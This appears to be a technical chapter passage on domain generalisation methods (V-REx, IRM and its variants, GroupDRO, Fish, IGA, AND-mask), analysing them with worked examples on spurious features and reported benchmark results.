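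Yeom and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on datasets with many rare classes. The case for their particular penalty rests on these experiments, because their theory gives it little support. They prove that the feature mismatch, measured by Wasserstein distance, is at most the expected penalty plus a measure of scatter plus the diameter of the feature space. But the Wasserstein distance between two distributions cannot exceed the diameter of the space they lie in, so the inequality would hold without the penalty. The bound on $R_i$ does explain why class-conditional mismatch matters.

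### Limits of class-conditional matching

Matching within classes assumes that the useful features of a class have the same distribution in every environment. Suppose most dogs in one country's photographs are huskies and most in another's are terriers. The distributions of size and coat features then differ between the environments even among images labelled "dog", so the penalty discourages these features although they help identify dogs. Because the labels don't record breed, the penalty can't distinguish a change in breed from a change in background.

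Matching features across the training environments also does not guarantee that they will match at test time, and theorists have proved that a model can fail even when its features match perfectly. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan (2022) found that most algorithms fail on Colored MNIST because their features are invariant on the training environments but not on the test environment. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, invariance made the representation worse for unseen hospitals.

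More recent results on Camelyon17 conflict with Galstyan's. Makino, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations*, used a penalty that ignores the label and compares how similar each example is to others from its own environment and to those from different ones. As they increased its weight, accuracy fell on held-out data from the training hospitals and rose on the unseen hospital. They saw the same pattern on a version of Colored MNIST in which every test digit is white, so colour is absent at test rather than misleading. The conflict with Galstyan's results may come from the difference in penalties. But Makino and colleagues chose the weight they highlight, 192, after looking at the test results. A user with data from only the training hospitals would have seen accuracy fall and lowered the weight.

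## Matching losses across environments with V-REx and IRM

V-REx compares one number per environment, the risk. Computing the risk requires labels, so the penalty can detect that colour predicts the label better in A than in B. MMD and CORAL do not detect this difference when they compare the colour feature alone.

### The V-REx penalty

For $m$ training environments with average risk $\bar R$, the penalty of Krueger and colleagues is the variance of the risks:

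$$\Omega_{\text{V-REx}}=\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}(R_e-\bar R)^2 .$$

At each training step, V-REx takes a batch from every environment and averages the loss within each batch. It then minimises the mean of these averages plus $\lambda$ times their variance. This requires no kernel or second network. With two environments, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the two average losses.

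| Rule | Error in A | Error in B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the colour | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0025 |
| Predict the shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always predict +1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Using shape raises the average risk by 0.10 and lowers the variance by 0.0025, so it gives a lower V-REx objective once $\lambda$ exceeds 40. With Krueger and colleagues' summed risks, the threshold is 80. The useless rule always has a higher objective than shape, because it has the same penalty and a higher risk.

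The gradient explains how this works during training. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) writes it as a weighted sum of the environments' own gradients:

$$\nabla L=\sum_{e}\frac1m\big[1+2\lambda(R_e-\bar R)\big]\nabla R_e .$$

V-REx gives more weight to environments with higher risk. If an environment's risk is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ below the average, its weight is negative, and training raises the loss there. This is how V-REx gives up the extra accuracy that colour provides in A. Fishr has a related effect, because the gradients it compares contain each example's prediction error.

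### Extrapolating past the worst environment

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (GroupDRO), from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), instead minimises the largest training risk, $\max_e R_e$. It protects against any mixture of the training environments, since the risk on a mixture can't exceed the risk on its worst component. But colour is more accurate than shape in both A and B, so a model trained with GroupDRO still relies on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under standard regularity conditions, a minimiser of the worst risk is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the risks with non-negative weights, so in that sense GroupDRO is still ERM on a reweighted dataset.

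Krueger and colleagues allow negative weights. Their minimax version, MM-REx, minimises the largest value of $\sum_e w_eR_e$ over weights that add up to 1 and are each at least $-k$:

$$\max_{w}\sum_e w_eR_e=(1+mk)\max_eR_e-k\sum_eR_e .$$

At $k=0$ this is GroupDRO. For larger $k$, it also covers environments that extend the differences between the training ones. In the two-feature example, a weight of $1+k$ on B and $-k$ on A gives an environment where colour is right $80-10k$ per cent of the time. Colour's error there is $0.2+0.1k$, so shape has the lower error once $k$ exceeds 0.5. The test environment, where colour is right 10% of the time, corresponds to $k=7$.

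V-REx extrapolates along the same line. When the model trains on cross-entropy instead of the error rate, the risk is still linear in colour's accuracy, so the best predictor under the V-REx objective is the best predictor for some imaginary environment further along the line. At $\lambda\approx24$, the weights on environments A and B are −0.5 and 1.5, which puts colour's accuracy at 75%, the same as shape's. Beyond that, the predictions follow shape. By $\lambda=100$, colour's logistic weight has fallen from 1.73 to about 0.57, while shape's remains at 1.10. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, colour's accuracy in the imaginary environment approaches 50% and its logistic weight approaches zero.

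The argument depends on the test environment lying roughly on this line. Two hospitals that differ in their scanners provide no information about a third that differs in its patients. Some points on the line also don't correspond to any possible environment. At $k=9$, for example, colour would be right −10% of the time. Krueger and colleagues accept such negative probabilities as a side effect.

They preferred V-REx to MM-REx in practice because its gradients change more smoothly as the risks approach each other. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) replaced the variance with the standard deviation. For two environments, this makes the penalty the same as in MM-REx, and the threshold in the example becomes $\lambda=2$.

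On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues kept the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM and changed only the penalty.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Worst training risk | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |

The theory predicts the contrast between the extrapolating methods and the worst-risk objective, but the settings were tuned on the test environment. On DomainBed's version of the task, with settings chosen using only the training environments, V-REx scored 52.1% and ERM 52.0%.

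Krueger and colleagues also tested V-REx and IRM when the environments differed in how common each class, digit or shade of colour was. They tried 340 random settings for each kind of imbalance. When the imbalance was strong, IRM never beat guessing, while V-REx beat guessing in 4.4% of trials for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades. These results favour V-REx, but a user who picked settings at random would usually have done no better than guessing with either method.

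All of these objectives stop working when a network memorises its training data. A large network can eventually fit nearly every training example, which leaves all the risks, and so the differences between them, close to zero. Krueger and colleagues found that plain ERM, trained long enough on Colored MNIST, reduced both the V-REx and the IRM penalty without including either in its loss. GroupDRO likewise needs strong regularisation in large networks. It therefore matters when the penalty is applied, and users often start with a small $\lambda$ and raise it partway through training, as in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which applied V-REx and IRM to the activations of language models.

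### Noisier labels in one environment

V-REx penalises any difference in risk between environments, even when it arises because one environment is harder. Suppose the labels in B are noisier, so that a classifier using shape is wrong 25% of the time in A and 35% in B. If colour depends on the recorded label, as in Colored MNIST, a classifier using colour still has error rates of 10% in A and 20% in B.

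| Rule | Error in A | Error in B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the colour | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0025 |
| Predict the shape | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.0025 |

The penalty no longer separates the two rules. Colour has the lower risk, so it beats shape at every $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 140, always predicting +1 beats both.

Switching to cross-entropy doesn't help. A predictor with logistic weight $a$ on either feature has a penalty of $0.0025a^2$, so at equal confidence the penalties are the same and colour has the lower loss. Extrapolation fails for the same reason. Along the line from A through B, when shape's accuracy has fallen to 50%, colour's is still 65%.

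Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx cannot distinguish underfitting from inherent noise. Their proofs that equal risks identify the causes of the label assume that the noise is the same in every environment. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out a similar weakness in GroupDRO. A group with very noisy labels keeps a high loss unless the model overfits to it. Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for noise in regression problems by subtracting a baseline, the variance of the labels, from each environment's risk, but this did not work.

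### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM compares best classifiers instead of risks. Arjovsky and colleagues call a predictor $w\circ\phi$ invariant if the same classifier $w$ is optimal on top of the representation $\phi$ in every environment at once:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_eR_e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_e(w'\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } e .$$

For squared error and cross-entropy, this means that the average label given the representation is the same in every environment. For cross-entropy with no limit on the form of $w$, *Against All Likelihood* (2026) restates the constraint as requiring the label to be independent of the environment given the representation. In the two-feature example, the best logistic weight on colour is $\ln 9\approx2.20$ in A and $\ln4\approx1.39$ in B, so colour violates the constraint. The best weight on shape is $\ln3\approx1.10$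 in both.

Checking the constraint exactly would mean solving a separate minimisation for every environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the network's output $f$ by a number $w$ fixed at 1, and penalises the slope of each risk with respect to that number:

$$\Omega_{\text{IRM}}=\frac1m\sum_e\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R_e(w\cdot f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2 .$$

A slope of zero means that no small rescaling of the output would reduce the risk in that environment. With a weight of 1.73 on colour, the slope in A is $1.73\times(0.10-0.15)\approx-0.087$, so more confident predictions would lower the risk there. The slope in B is +0.087, so less confident predictions would lower the risk. The penalty is 0.0075 for colour and zero for shape.

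Arjovsky and colleagues first considered penalising the distance between the environments' best classifiers. That distance jumps as a feature's scale approaches zero, because the classifier's weights grow ever larger to compensate, whereas the slope changes smoothly. They estimate the squared slope without bias by multiplying the slopes from two separate batches from the same environment, since squaring the slope from a single batch would add the sampling noise to the penalty.

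The motivating regression problem in *Invariant Risk Minimization* shows where IRM and V-REx differ. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The target is $Y=X_1+\text{noise}$, where the noise also has variance $\sigma^2$. An effect of the target is $X_2=Y+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1. The training environments have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$.

| Rule | Risk at σ² = 10 | Risk at σ² = 20 | V-REx penalty | IRMv1 penalty |
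|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict $X_1$ | 10 | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| Predict $X_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

V-REx selects the predictor that uses the effect, $X_2$, at every $\lambda$, though that predictor fails as soon as something else changes $X_2$. IRM does not penalise predicting from the cause, $X_1$, because the best coefficient on $X_1$ is 1 however noisy the target is. Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. In one set-up where the noise in the target varied, the squared error in the weights on non-causal variables was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM. When the noise in the effects varied instead, both methods did well.

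This advantage disappears in the noisy version of the two-feature example. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise to vary only if the expected target given its causes stays fixed. Noise centred on zero meets this condition, but flipping more labels violates it. The average label at shape +1 falls from 0.5 in A to 0.3 in B, so shape fails IRM's test too.

### Too few environments

The first major objection to IRM is that it can require more training environments than there are spurious features. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied data in which every feature is Gaussian and centred on the label times some mean. The means of the invariant features are fixed, while those of the $d_e$ spurious features change between environments. They proved that, for linear representations, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if the number of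 environments exceeds $d_e$. Otherwise, if the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation that includes spurious features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower risk than that predictor.

For example, suppose two spurious features have variance 1, and their means for label +1 are (3, 1) in A and (1, 3) in B. Each feature alone changes between environments, but their sum, divided by $\sqrt2$, has mean 2.83 and variance 1 in both. The best classifier on this sum is therefore the same in A and B and has the same risk, so its IRM and V-REx penalties are both zero. It is right 99.8% of the time, compared with 84% for a classifier on an invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, so both methods use the sum. In a test environment with means (−3, −1), nearly all of the resulting predictions are wrong.

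Comparing A and B cannot reveal that the sum is spurious, because its joint distribution with the label is the same in both. A third environment would usually reveal it. The two-feature example avoids this problem because it has one spurious feature and two environments. Photographs may have thousands of spurious features, and most benchmarks have only a handful of environments.

For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that, near the training data, uses only the invariant features and, everywhere else, behaves like ERM. In high dimensions, almost all the examples from an environment lie within a ball around its mean. Only the rare examples outside these balls contribute to the penalty, so it is exponentially small in $d_e$. Almost all the examples from a sufficiently different test environment fall outside the balls, where the predictor behaves like ERM. If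 the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough in that environment, the error exceeds 97% in the limit. Similar results hold for V-REx. The theorem shows that such a predictor nearly minimises the objective, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would find it. To behave this way, a network would have to learn a very particular boundary around its training data.

### Slopes that vanish for the wrong reason

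Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, objected to the step from IRM to IRMv1. They studied two binary features, as in the example here, with half the squared error as the loss. When shape was wrong 25% of the time and colour was wrong 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments, IRMv1 with large $\lambda$ predicted from shape alone, as intended. They then made shape wrong only 10% of the time, and colour wrong 20% and 25% of the time in training and 90% at test.

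| Predictor | Loss, colour wrong 20% | Loss, colour wrong 25% | Loss at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relied on colour more than ERM did, and the algebra explains why. Let the output have the sign of shape, with size $u$ when shape and colour agree and $v$ when they disagree. A zero slope requires the average of $(f-y)f$ to be zero. This average is linear in colour's error rate, so if it is zero in two environments, it is zero in all of them, which requires either $u=v$ or $u+v=1.25$. If $u=v$, the solutions are the shape-only predictor ($u=v=0.8$) and the constant zero. If $u+v=1.25$, the two sizes are 0.956 and 0.294, in either order. Of these four solutions, the one with $u=0.956$ has the lowest training loss, and more training environments of the same kind would not remove it.

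The original constraint excludes this solution because an unrestricted classifier could adjust the outputs 0.956 and 0.294 separately, whereas a single multiplier has to rescale both together. For this loss, the extra solutions exist only when predictions from shape are wrong less than about 15% of the time, so the example with 25% has none.

All three predictors predict the label that shape indicates on every input, so all are 90% accurate at test, and the harm here is to confidence. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments with small networks on the corresponding Colored MNIST task, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

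They raised two further problems. The first is that sampling noise can remove the good solutions to the slope condition. The condition has a good solution with three environments in which predicting from shape is wrong 25% of the time and predicting from colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. But if each error rate shifts by half a percentage point or less, as it might through sampling, the only exact solution is the constant zero. A moderate $\lambda$ tolerates such noise, but there is no principled way to choose $\lambda$. The second problem affects even the original constraint, because an invariant predictor's loss can vary across environments. They built a family of environments with two invariant predictors, one with a loss of 0.47 everywhere and another with a loss of $0.47+0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies by environment. If $\theta$ is negative throughout training, IRM chooses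 the second predictor, which does worse than the first when $\theta$ is positive. A large enough V-REx penalty would favour the first.

### Repairs

That last case suggests combining the two penalties. So does the false solution, because its training losses differ (0.15 and 0.17) while those of the shape-only predictor are equal. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) proposed PAIR, which treats the average risk and the invariance penalties as separate objectives. PAIR looks for a model where no objective can improve without worsening another, and gives invariance priority. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) describes an implementation whose three objectives are the ERM loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty.

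*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposed MRI, which requires the average output given the label to match across environments. IRM instead matches the average label given the output. MRI is therefore class-conditional matching applied to the prediction. On one version of Colored MNIST, the test cross-entropy was 0.64 for MRI, 0.69 for IRMv1 and 1.44 for ERM. A model that always answers "50%" scores 0.69, so IRMv1 did no better than guessing. MRI also has the limits of class-conditional matching, including trouble when the make-up of a class changes.

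IRM can also fail when shape determines the label exactly. Colour then adds nothing once shape is known, so a representation that keeps both satisfies IRM's constraint, and a network could still learn to rely on colour. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) added a preference for the lowest-entropy representation among the accurate invariant ones, which would drop colour. This helps only if the spurious feature is the one that adds entropy.

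Others changed the training procedure. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gave each environment its own classifier and averaged them to make predictions, which turns the constraint into an equilibrium where no environment can lower its risk by changing its own classifier. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) reworked this idea as BLOC-IRM, and recommended small batches and testing on several environments instead of one. The paper reports improvements over all its baselines across seven datasets.

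The total-variation versions change the penalty's formula. Total variation measures how much a function changes over its domain, and engineers use it to remove noise from images without blurring the edges. Lai and Wang (2024) showed in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* that, under mild conditions, the IRMv1 penalty is a total variation of the risk with squared slopes. They proposed averaging the absolute slopes and squaring the result instead. If the slopes in two environments are 0 and 0.2, the original penalty is 0.02 and the new one is 0.01, so a large slope in one environment counts for less.

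Their theory also called for a penalty weight that depends on the representation, but gave no way to compute it. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, trained a second set of parameters $\Psi$ to produce the weight:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_w[R(w\circ\phi)]+\max_{\Psi}\ \lambda(\Psi,\phi)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_w|\nabla_wR(w\circ\phi)|\big)^2\Big\}.$$

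Training alternates between updating $\phi$ to lower the whole objective and updating $\Psi$ to raise the penalty. Wang and colleagues report that this outperformed the fixed-weight version in most of their experiments.

The theory gives less support for the learned weight than it appears to. The squared term is never negative, so for a fixed $\phi$ the maximisation pushes $\lambda$ to the largest value its parameters allow. In practice, the limits on those parameters, the learning rate and the length of training determine $\lambda$. The convergence theorem sets the length of the $k$-th step to $1/k^p$ with $p>1$. The total length of these steps is finite, so the parameters converge whether or not they have reached a solution.

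## Matching average gradients with Fish

Fish uses the slopes of each environment's risk with respect to every weight in the network, whereas IRMv1 uses one slope per environment. Fish favours solutions where these slopes are similar across environments.

### Steps that help every environment

Let $g_e=\nabla_\theta R_e(\theta)$ be the average gradient in environment $e$. A small step of length $\alpha$ against A's gradient changes the risk in B by

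$$R_B(\theta-\alpha g_A)-R_B(\theta)\approx-\alpha\,g_A\cdot g_B .$$

If the inner product $g_A\cdot g_B$ is positive, a step that lowers the risk in A also lowers it in B. If it is negative, the same step raises the risk in B. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract the average inner product over all pairs of environments from the ERM loss:

$$L=\frac1m\sum_eR_e-\gamma\,\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}g_i\cdot g_j .$$

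The inner products themselves are cheap to compute, because the sum over all pairs is half of $\lVert\sum_i g_i\rVert^2-\sum_i\lVert g_i\rVert^2$. Minimising the objective is expensive. The objective already contains first derivatives of the risk, so its own gradient contains second derivatives:

$$\nabla(g_A\cdot g_B)=H_Ag_B+H_Bg_A .$$

Here $H_e$ is the Hessian of $R_e$, the matrix of its second derivatives, with a row and a column for every weight. Software can compute $H_Ag_B$ without storing $H_A$, but it has to differentiate through the first gradient calculation, which takes extra time and memory.

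### The Fish algorithm

Fish avoids second derivatives by changing the order of the training steps. Each round works as follows:

1. Copy the current weights $\theta$ to $\tilde\theta$.
2. Put the environments in random order.
3. Draw a batch from the first environment, compute its gradient $\tilde g$ at $\tilde\theta$, and update the copy: $\tilde\theta\leftarrow\tilde\theta-\alpha\tilde g$. Do the same for each remaining environment, starting from where the previous step ended.
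4. Move the original weights part of the way to the copy: $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\epsilon(\tilde\theta-\theta)$.

With $\epsilon=1$, Fish is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on batches that each come from one environment. Shi and colleagues used values of $\epsilon$ between 0.01 and 0.1 on real datasets. When there were many environments, they sampled five or ten per round.

A Taylor expansion shows where the inner product comes from. Suppose the order is A, then B. The step on A moves the copy by $-\alpha g_A$, so B's gradient at the new position is about $g_B-\alpha H_Bg_A$. After both steps,

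$$\tilde\theta-\theta=-\alpha(g_A+g_B)+\alpha^2H_Bg_A+O(\alpha^3).$$

The opposite order gives $H_Ag_B$ instead of $H_Bg_A$. Both orders are equally likely, so the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde\theta-\theta]=-\alpha(g_A+g_B)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\nabla(g_A\cdot g_B)+O(\alpha^3).$$

The part proportional to $\alpha$ is the usual ERM update, and the part proportional to $\alpha^2$ moves the weights towards a larger inner product. (One line of the published proof has the opposite sign on this term, but the lines around it agree with the formula here.)

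Comparing this with the gradient of $L$ gives an implied weight of $\gamma=\alpha/4$ for two environments and $\alpha(m-1)/4$ for $m$ environments. With three environments and a learning rate of 0.001, $\gamma$ is only 0.0005. Shi and colleagues proved that the extra term points in the right direction as $\alpha$ approaches zero, but its size relative to the ERM update also approaches zero. They also tried a variant, SmoothFish, that scales the extra term separately. The scale made little difference on six datasets.

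The same expansion applies to ordinary training on shuffled data (ERM), which also takes small steps on batches in random order. ERM therefore raises the inner product between the gradients of batches that mix environments. Any advantage of Fish over ERM must come from drawing each batch from a single environment.

### Tests with known spurious features

Shi and colleagues built a linear problem with four binary features to show how ERM fails. In every environment, half of the examples have all four features off and label 0. Another 40% have label 1 and two features on. One of the two is always the first feature, and the other is the second feature in one training environment, the third in the other training environment and the fourth in the test environment. The last 10% have only the first feature on, and 30% of these have label 1.

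The fourth feature is never on in training, so the model treats test examples with label 1 as if only the first feature were on. Predicting 0 for that pattern gives 97% accuracy in training and 57% at test, while predicting 1 gives 93% in both.

| Method | Weights on the four features | Offset | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.8, 3.3, 3.3, 0.0 | −2.7 | 97% | 57% |
| Direct optimisation of the objective | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.0 | −0.4 | 93% | 93% |
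| Fish | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.0 | −0.4 | 93% | 93% |

Fish gave the invariant feature the largest weight but did not drop the spurious ones. The pattern that decides the result scores close to zero under every method (2.8 − 2.7 for ERM and 0.4 − 0.4 for Fish, after rounding), so a small change in the weights makes the difference between 57% and 93% accuracy.

The coloured-sprites test is more demanding. Shi and colleagues used images of squares and ovals to make $N$ training environments, each with its own colour for squares and another for ovals. In one environment, for example, every square is pink and every oval is purple. The test images use the same $2N$ colours, but colour has no relation to shape.

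ERM, Fish and direct optimisation all reached 100% training accuracy as $N$ varied from 5 to 50. Test accuracy for Fish and direct optimisation exceeded 90% from $N=10$ and came close to 100% from $N=20$. ERM stayed near chance until $N=20$ and reached 95% only from $N=40$, when there were many more colours to memorise. Fish ran about ten times as fast as direct optimisation.

V-REx would not detect this problem, because a network that memorises every colour has zero risk in all the training environments. The gradients can still differ between environments. In a linear model with one weight per colour, each environment would change, of the colour weights, only those for its own two colours. For every pair of environments, shape would then add to the inner product of their gradients, but colour would not.

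As a control, Shi and colleagues ran Fish on batches that mixed the environments at random. The accuracies below are for the test environments (for FMoW, the region with the lowest accuracy).

| Dataset | Fish | Fish with random batches | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured sprites, 10 environments | 100.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 34.3% | 33.4% | 31.7% |
| VLCS | 77.6% | 77.7% | 77.5% |
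| PACS | 85.5% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| OfficeHome (household and office objects) | 68.6% | 66.5% | 66.5% |

On the sprites, the whole gain comes from grouping batches by environment. In a related control, Reptile, the meta-learning algorithm that Fish adapts, took all the steps of a round on batches from the same environment and stayed at 50% for every $N$. The evidence from the other datasets is weaker. Shi and colleagues wrote that random batches did worse on all of them, but on VLCS the three results are practically equal, and on PACS Fish only matched ERM.

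### The two features under Fish

In the two-feature example, the spurious feature uses the same weight in both environments. Take a logistic model with one weight for shape and one for colour, both starting at zero. Each component of the gradient is then minus half the feature's average product with the label:

$$g_A=(-0.25,\,-0.40),\qquad g_B=(-0.25,\,-0.30).$$

The inner product is $0.0625+0.12=0.1825$, and about two thirds of it, 0.12, comes from colour. If colour had been 85% accurate in both environments, it would have contributed 0.1225, so the difference between 90% and 80% lowers the inner product by only 0.0025. A large inner product shows that the features are useful in both environments, but not that they are equally useful.

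The effect on training is worse than this suggests. At zero weights, the gradient of the inner product is $(-0.185,-0.219)$. Both entries are negative because the gradients are longer, and their inner product is larger, where the model is more wrong. ERM moves the weights in the direction $(0.25,0.35)$, and the extra term subtracts $\gamma(0.185,0.219)$. This slows learning of both features, but shape loses a larger fraction of its update than colour.

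Dividing the inner product by the lengths of the gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.991 here. The gradient of this cosine is about $(0.004,-0.022)$, which correctly favours shape over colour. Shi and colleagues used this normalised version when they optimised the objective directly, to avoid exploding gradients, but Fish approximates the unnormalised one. Even with the cosine, $\gamma$ would have to exceed about 16 to stop colour's weight from growing at the first step.

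The gradients change as the model learns, so the table compares the starting point with two other models. Its last column gives the spread of the two gradients around their mean, $\tfrac14\lVert g_A-g_B\rVert^2$.

| Weights (shape, colour) | Gradient in A | Gradient in B | Cross-entropy | Inner product | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0, 0) | (−0.25, −0.40) | (−0.25, −0.30) | 0.693 | 0.1825 | 0.0025 |
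| Shape only (1.10, 0) | (0, −0.30) | (0, −0.225) | 0.562 | 0.0675 | 0.0014 |
| ERM solution (1.10, 1.73) | (0.015, −0.043) | (−0.015, 0.043) | 0.354 | −0.0021 | 0.0021 |

At the ERM solution, the two gradients point in opposite directions because they add up to zero. Slightly more weight on colour would lower the risk in A and raise it in B. This conflict appears only after the model has learned to rely on colour. At the shape-only model, adding a little weight on colour would lower the risk in both A and B.

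The shape-only model has a lower objective than the ERM solution once $\gamma$ exceeds about 3. But above about 1.8, the untrained model has a lower objective than both, because its gradients are so large. Fish's implied $\gamma$ is far smaller, only 0.025 even at a learning rate of 0.1, so in this example Fish would finish very close to the ERM solution. That fits DomainBed's Colored MNIST results, where Fish scored 51.6%, slightly below ERM.

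### Penalising the distance between gradients

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, proposed a penalty on the spread in the table's last column. Their method is Inter-environment Gradient Alignment (IGA), and for $m$ environments the penalty is

$$\Omega_{\text{IGA}}=\frac1m\sum_e\lVert g_e-\bar g\rVert^2 ,$$

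where $\bar g$ is the mean gradient. The two approaches are related by

$$-2\,g_A\cdot g_B=\lVert g_A-g_B\rVert^2-\lVert g_A\rVert^2-\lVert g_B\rVert^2 .$$

Rewarding the inner product therefore penalises the distance between gradients and rewards their length. IGA penalises only the distance. At zero weights, colour accounts for all of the 0.0025 penalty, and the shape-only model has the smallest penalty of the three in the table. The shape-only model has a lower penalised loss than the ERM solution once $\lambda$ exceeds about 320, and the untrained model's penalised loss is never lower than the shape-only model's.

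Koyama and Yamaguchi work through a regression problem in which $X_1$ causes the target and $X_2$ is an effect of the target whose strength varies by environment. Making the penalty zero forces the weight on $X_2$ to 0, but it also forces the weight on $X_1$ to 2, twice the correct value. They correct this by measuring the loss after one more step along the mean gradient, which brings the weight on $X_1$ back to 1 if the step has the right length.

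On Colored MNIST, IGA was 62.0% accurate in its worst environment, compared with 59.2% for IRM and 17.2% for ERM. Koyama and Yamaguchi had to compute every gradient on the full training set, because small batches add sampling noise to the measured spread of gradients across environments, and they could not train a good model with full-batch gradients. Fish is better suited to small batches because the inner product of gradients from two independent batches is correct on average.

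Shi and colleagues objected that IGA is identical to ERM whenever the ERM solution is optimal in every training environment, because all the gradients are then zero and so is their spread. They wrote that their own method avoids this problem because it favours other solutions as long as the gradients align.

The objection to IGA is correct. In the linear problem, one set of weights can fit both training environments as well as any model could and still fail at test. But the same objection applies to Fish. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are both zero, then $H_Ag_B+H_Bg_A$ is also zero, so the inner-product term has zero gradient at that solution. After a small disturbance, Fish would return to it unless the learning rate were so large that ordinary gradient descent would be unstable too. Fish can end up elsewhere only by taking a different path earlier in training or by stopping early.

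The premise is also often false. When the strength of the spurious feature varies, as in Colored MNIST, the ERM solution is not optimal in every environment, so IGA's penalty is above zero.

### Dropping updates that conflict

Another group of methods leaves the loss unchanged and edits the gradient. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, illustrate the motivation with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. Red arrows show the moves in one, and a previous owner has written the solutions in the other. Averaging the gradients from both books can teach a network both shortcuts, because each lowers the loss on one book. The paper compares averaging to a logical OR and proposes a logical AND instead.

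Their AND-mask looks at each weight separately. With $d$ environments, it keeps the average gradient for weight $j$ only if

$$\Big|\sum_e\operatorname{sign}(g_{e,j})\Big|\ge\tau d ,$$

and otherwise sets it to zero. At $\tau=1$, all the environments must agree on the sign. Parascandolo and colleagues derived the rule from the geometric mean of the gradients, which is zero if any factor is zero. They also proved that if the gradients are pure noise, the expected squared length of the masked step shrinks exponentially with the number of environments, whereas that of the averaged step shrinks only in proportion to $1/d$.

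In the two-feature example, the gradient signs agree for both features at the start, so the mask removes nothing. With small steps and no momentum, training continues until the weights reach about 0.9 for shape and 1.3 for colour, where the signs no longer agree for either feature. Colour's weight is lower than the 1.73 that ERM gives it but larger than shape's, so the model still follows colour when the two features disagree.

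Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) found in *SAND-mask* that the mask can block too many updates. If the gradient signs are random, they all agree with probability $2/2^n$ for $n$ environments, so the mask blocks half of the updates with two environments and 94% with five. Training can stall in "dead zones", where the mask blocks the updates, unless the optimiser's momentum carries the weights through. Accuracy on one of the original test problems depended strongly on the momentum setting. SAND-mask replaces the yes-or-no decision with a continuous weight that depends on how well the gradients agree in both sign and size.

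Both masks also depend on how the network represents its features. Koyama and Yamaguchi ran linear tests in which each feature had its own input, then repeated them after mixing the inputs with a matrix. In one test with five environments, AND-mask had an error of 0.00 on the original inputs and 0.46 on the mixed ones, while IGA had 0.00 on both. In another, AND-mask's error rose from 0.01 to 0.50, while IGA did poorly on both versions. Rotating the axes changes the signs of individual gradient entries but not the inner products or distances between gradients. In a deep network, there is little reason to expect each weight to correspond to one feature.

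### Gradient matching since 2025

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, argue that Fish's sequential steps cause problems. On Colored MNIST and PACS, they found that the angles between Fish's updates and the environments' gradients fluctuated widely, with no significant improvement over ERM. Shi and colleagues had found that Fish kept the normalised inner product higher than ERM did on the sprites and five real datasets. Both findings could be right, because the two groups measured different angles.

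POGM, a method from Do and colleagues, trains a separate copy of the model on each environment from the same starting point. It then combines the resulting weight changes, giving more influence to those that agree least with the average, and limits how far the result can move from the ERM update. POGM needs no second derivatives. On Colored MNIST, it reached 66.3% when settings were chosen on the test environment, but every variant stayed near 51% when settings were chosen on the training environments.

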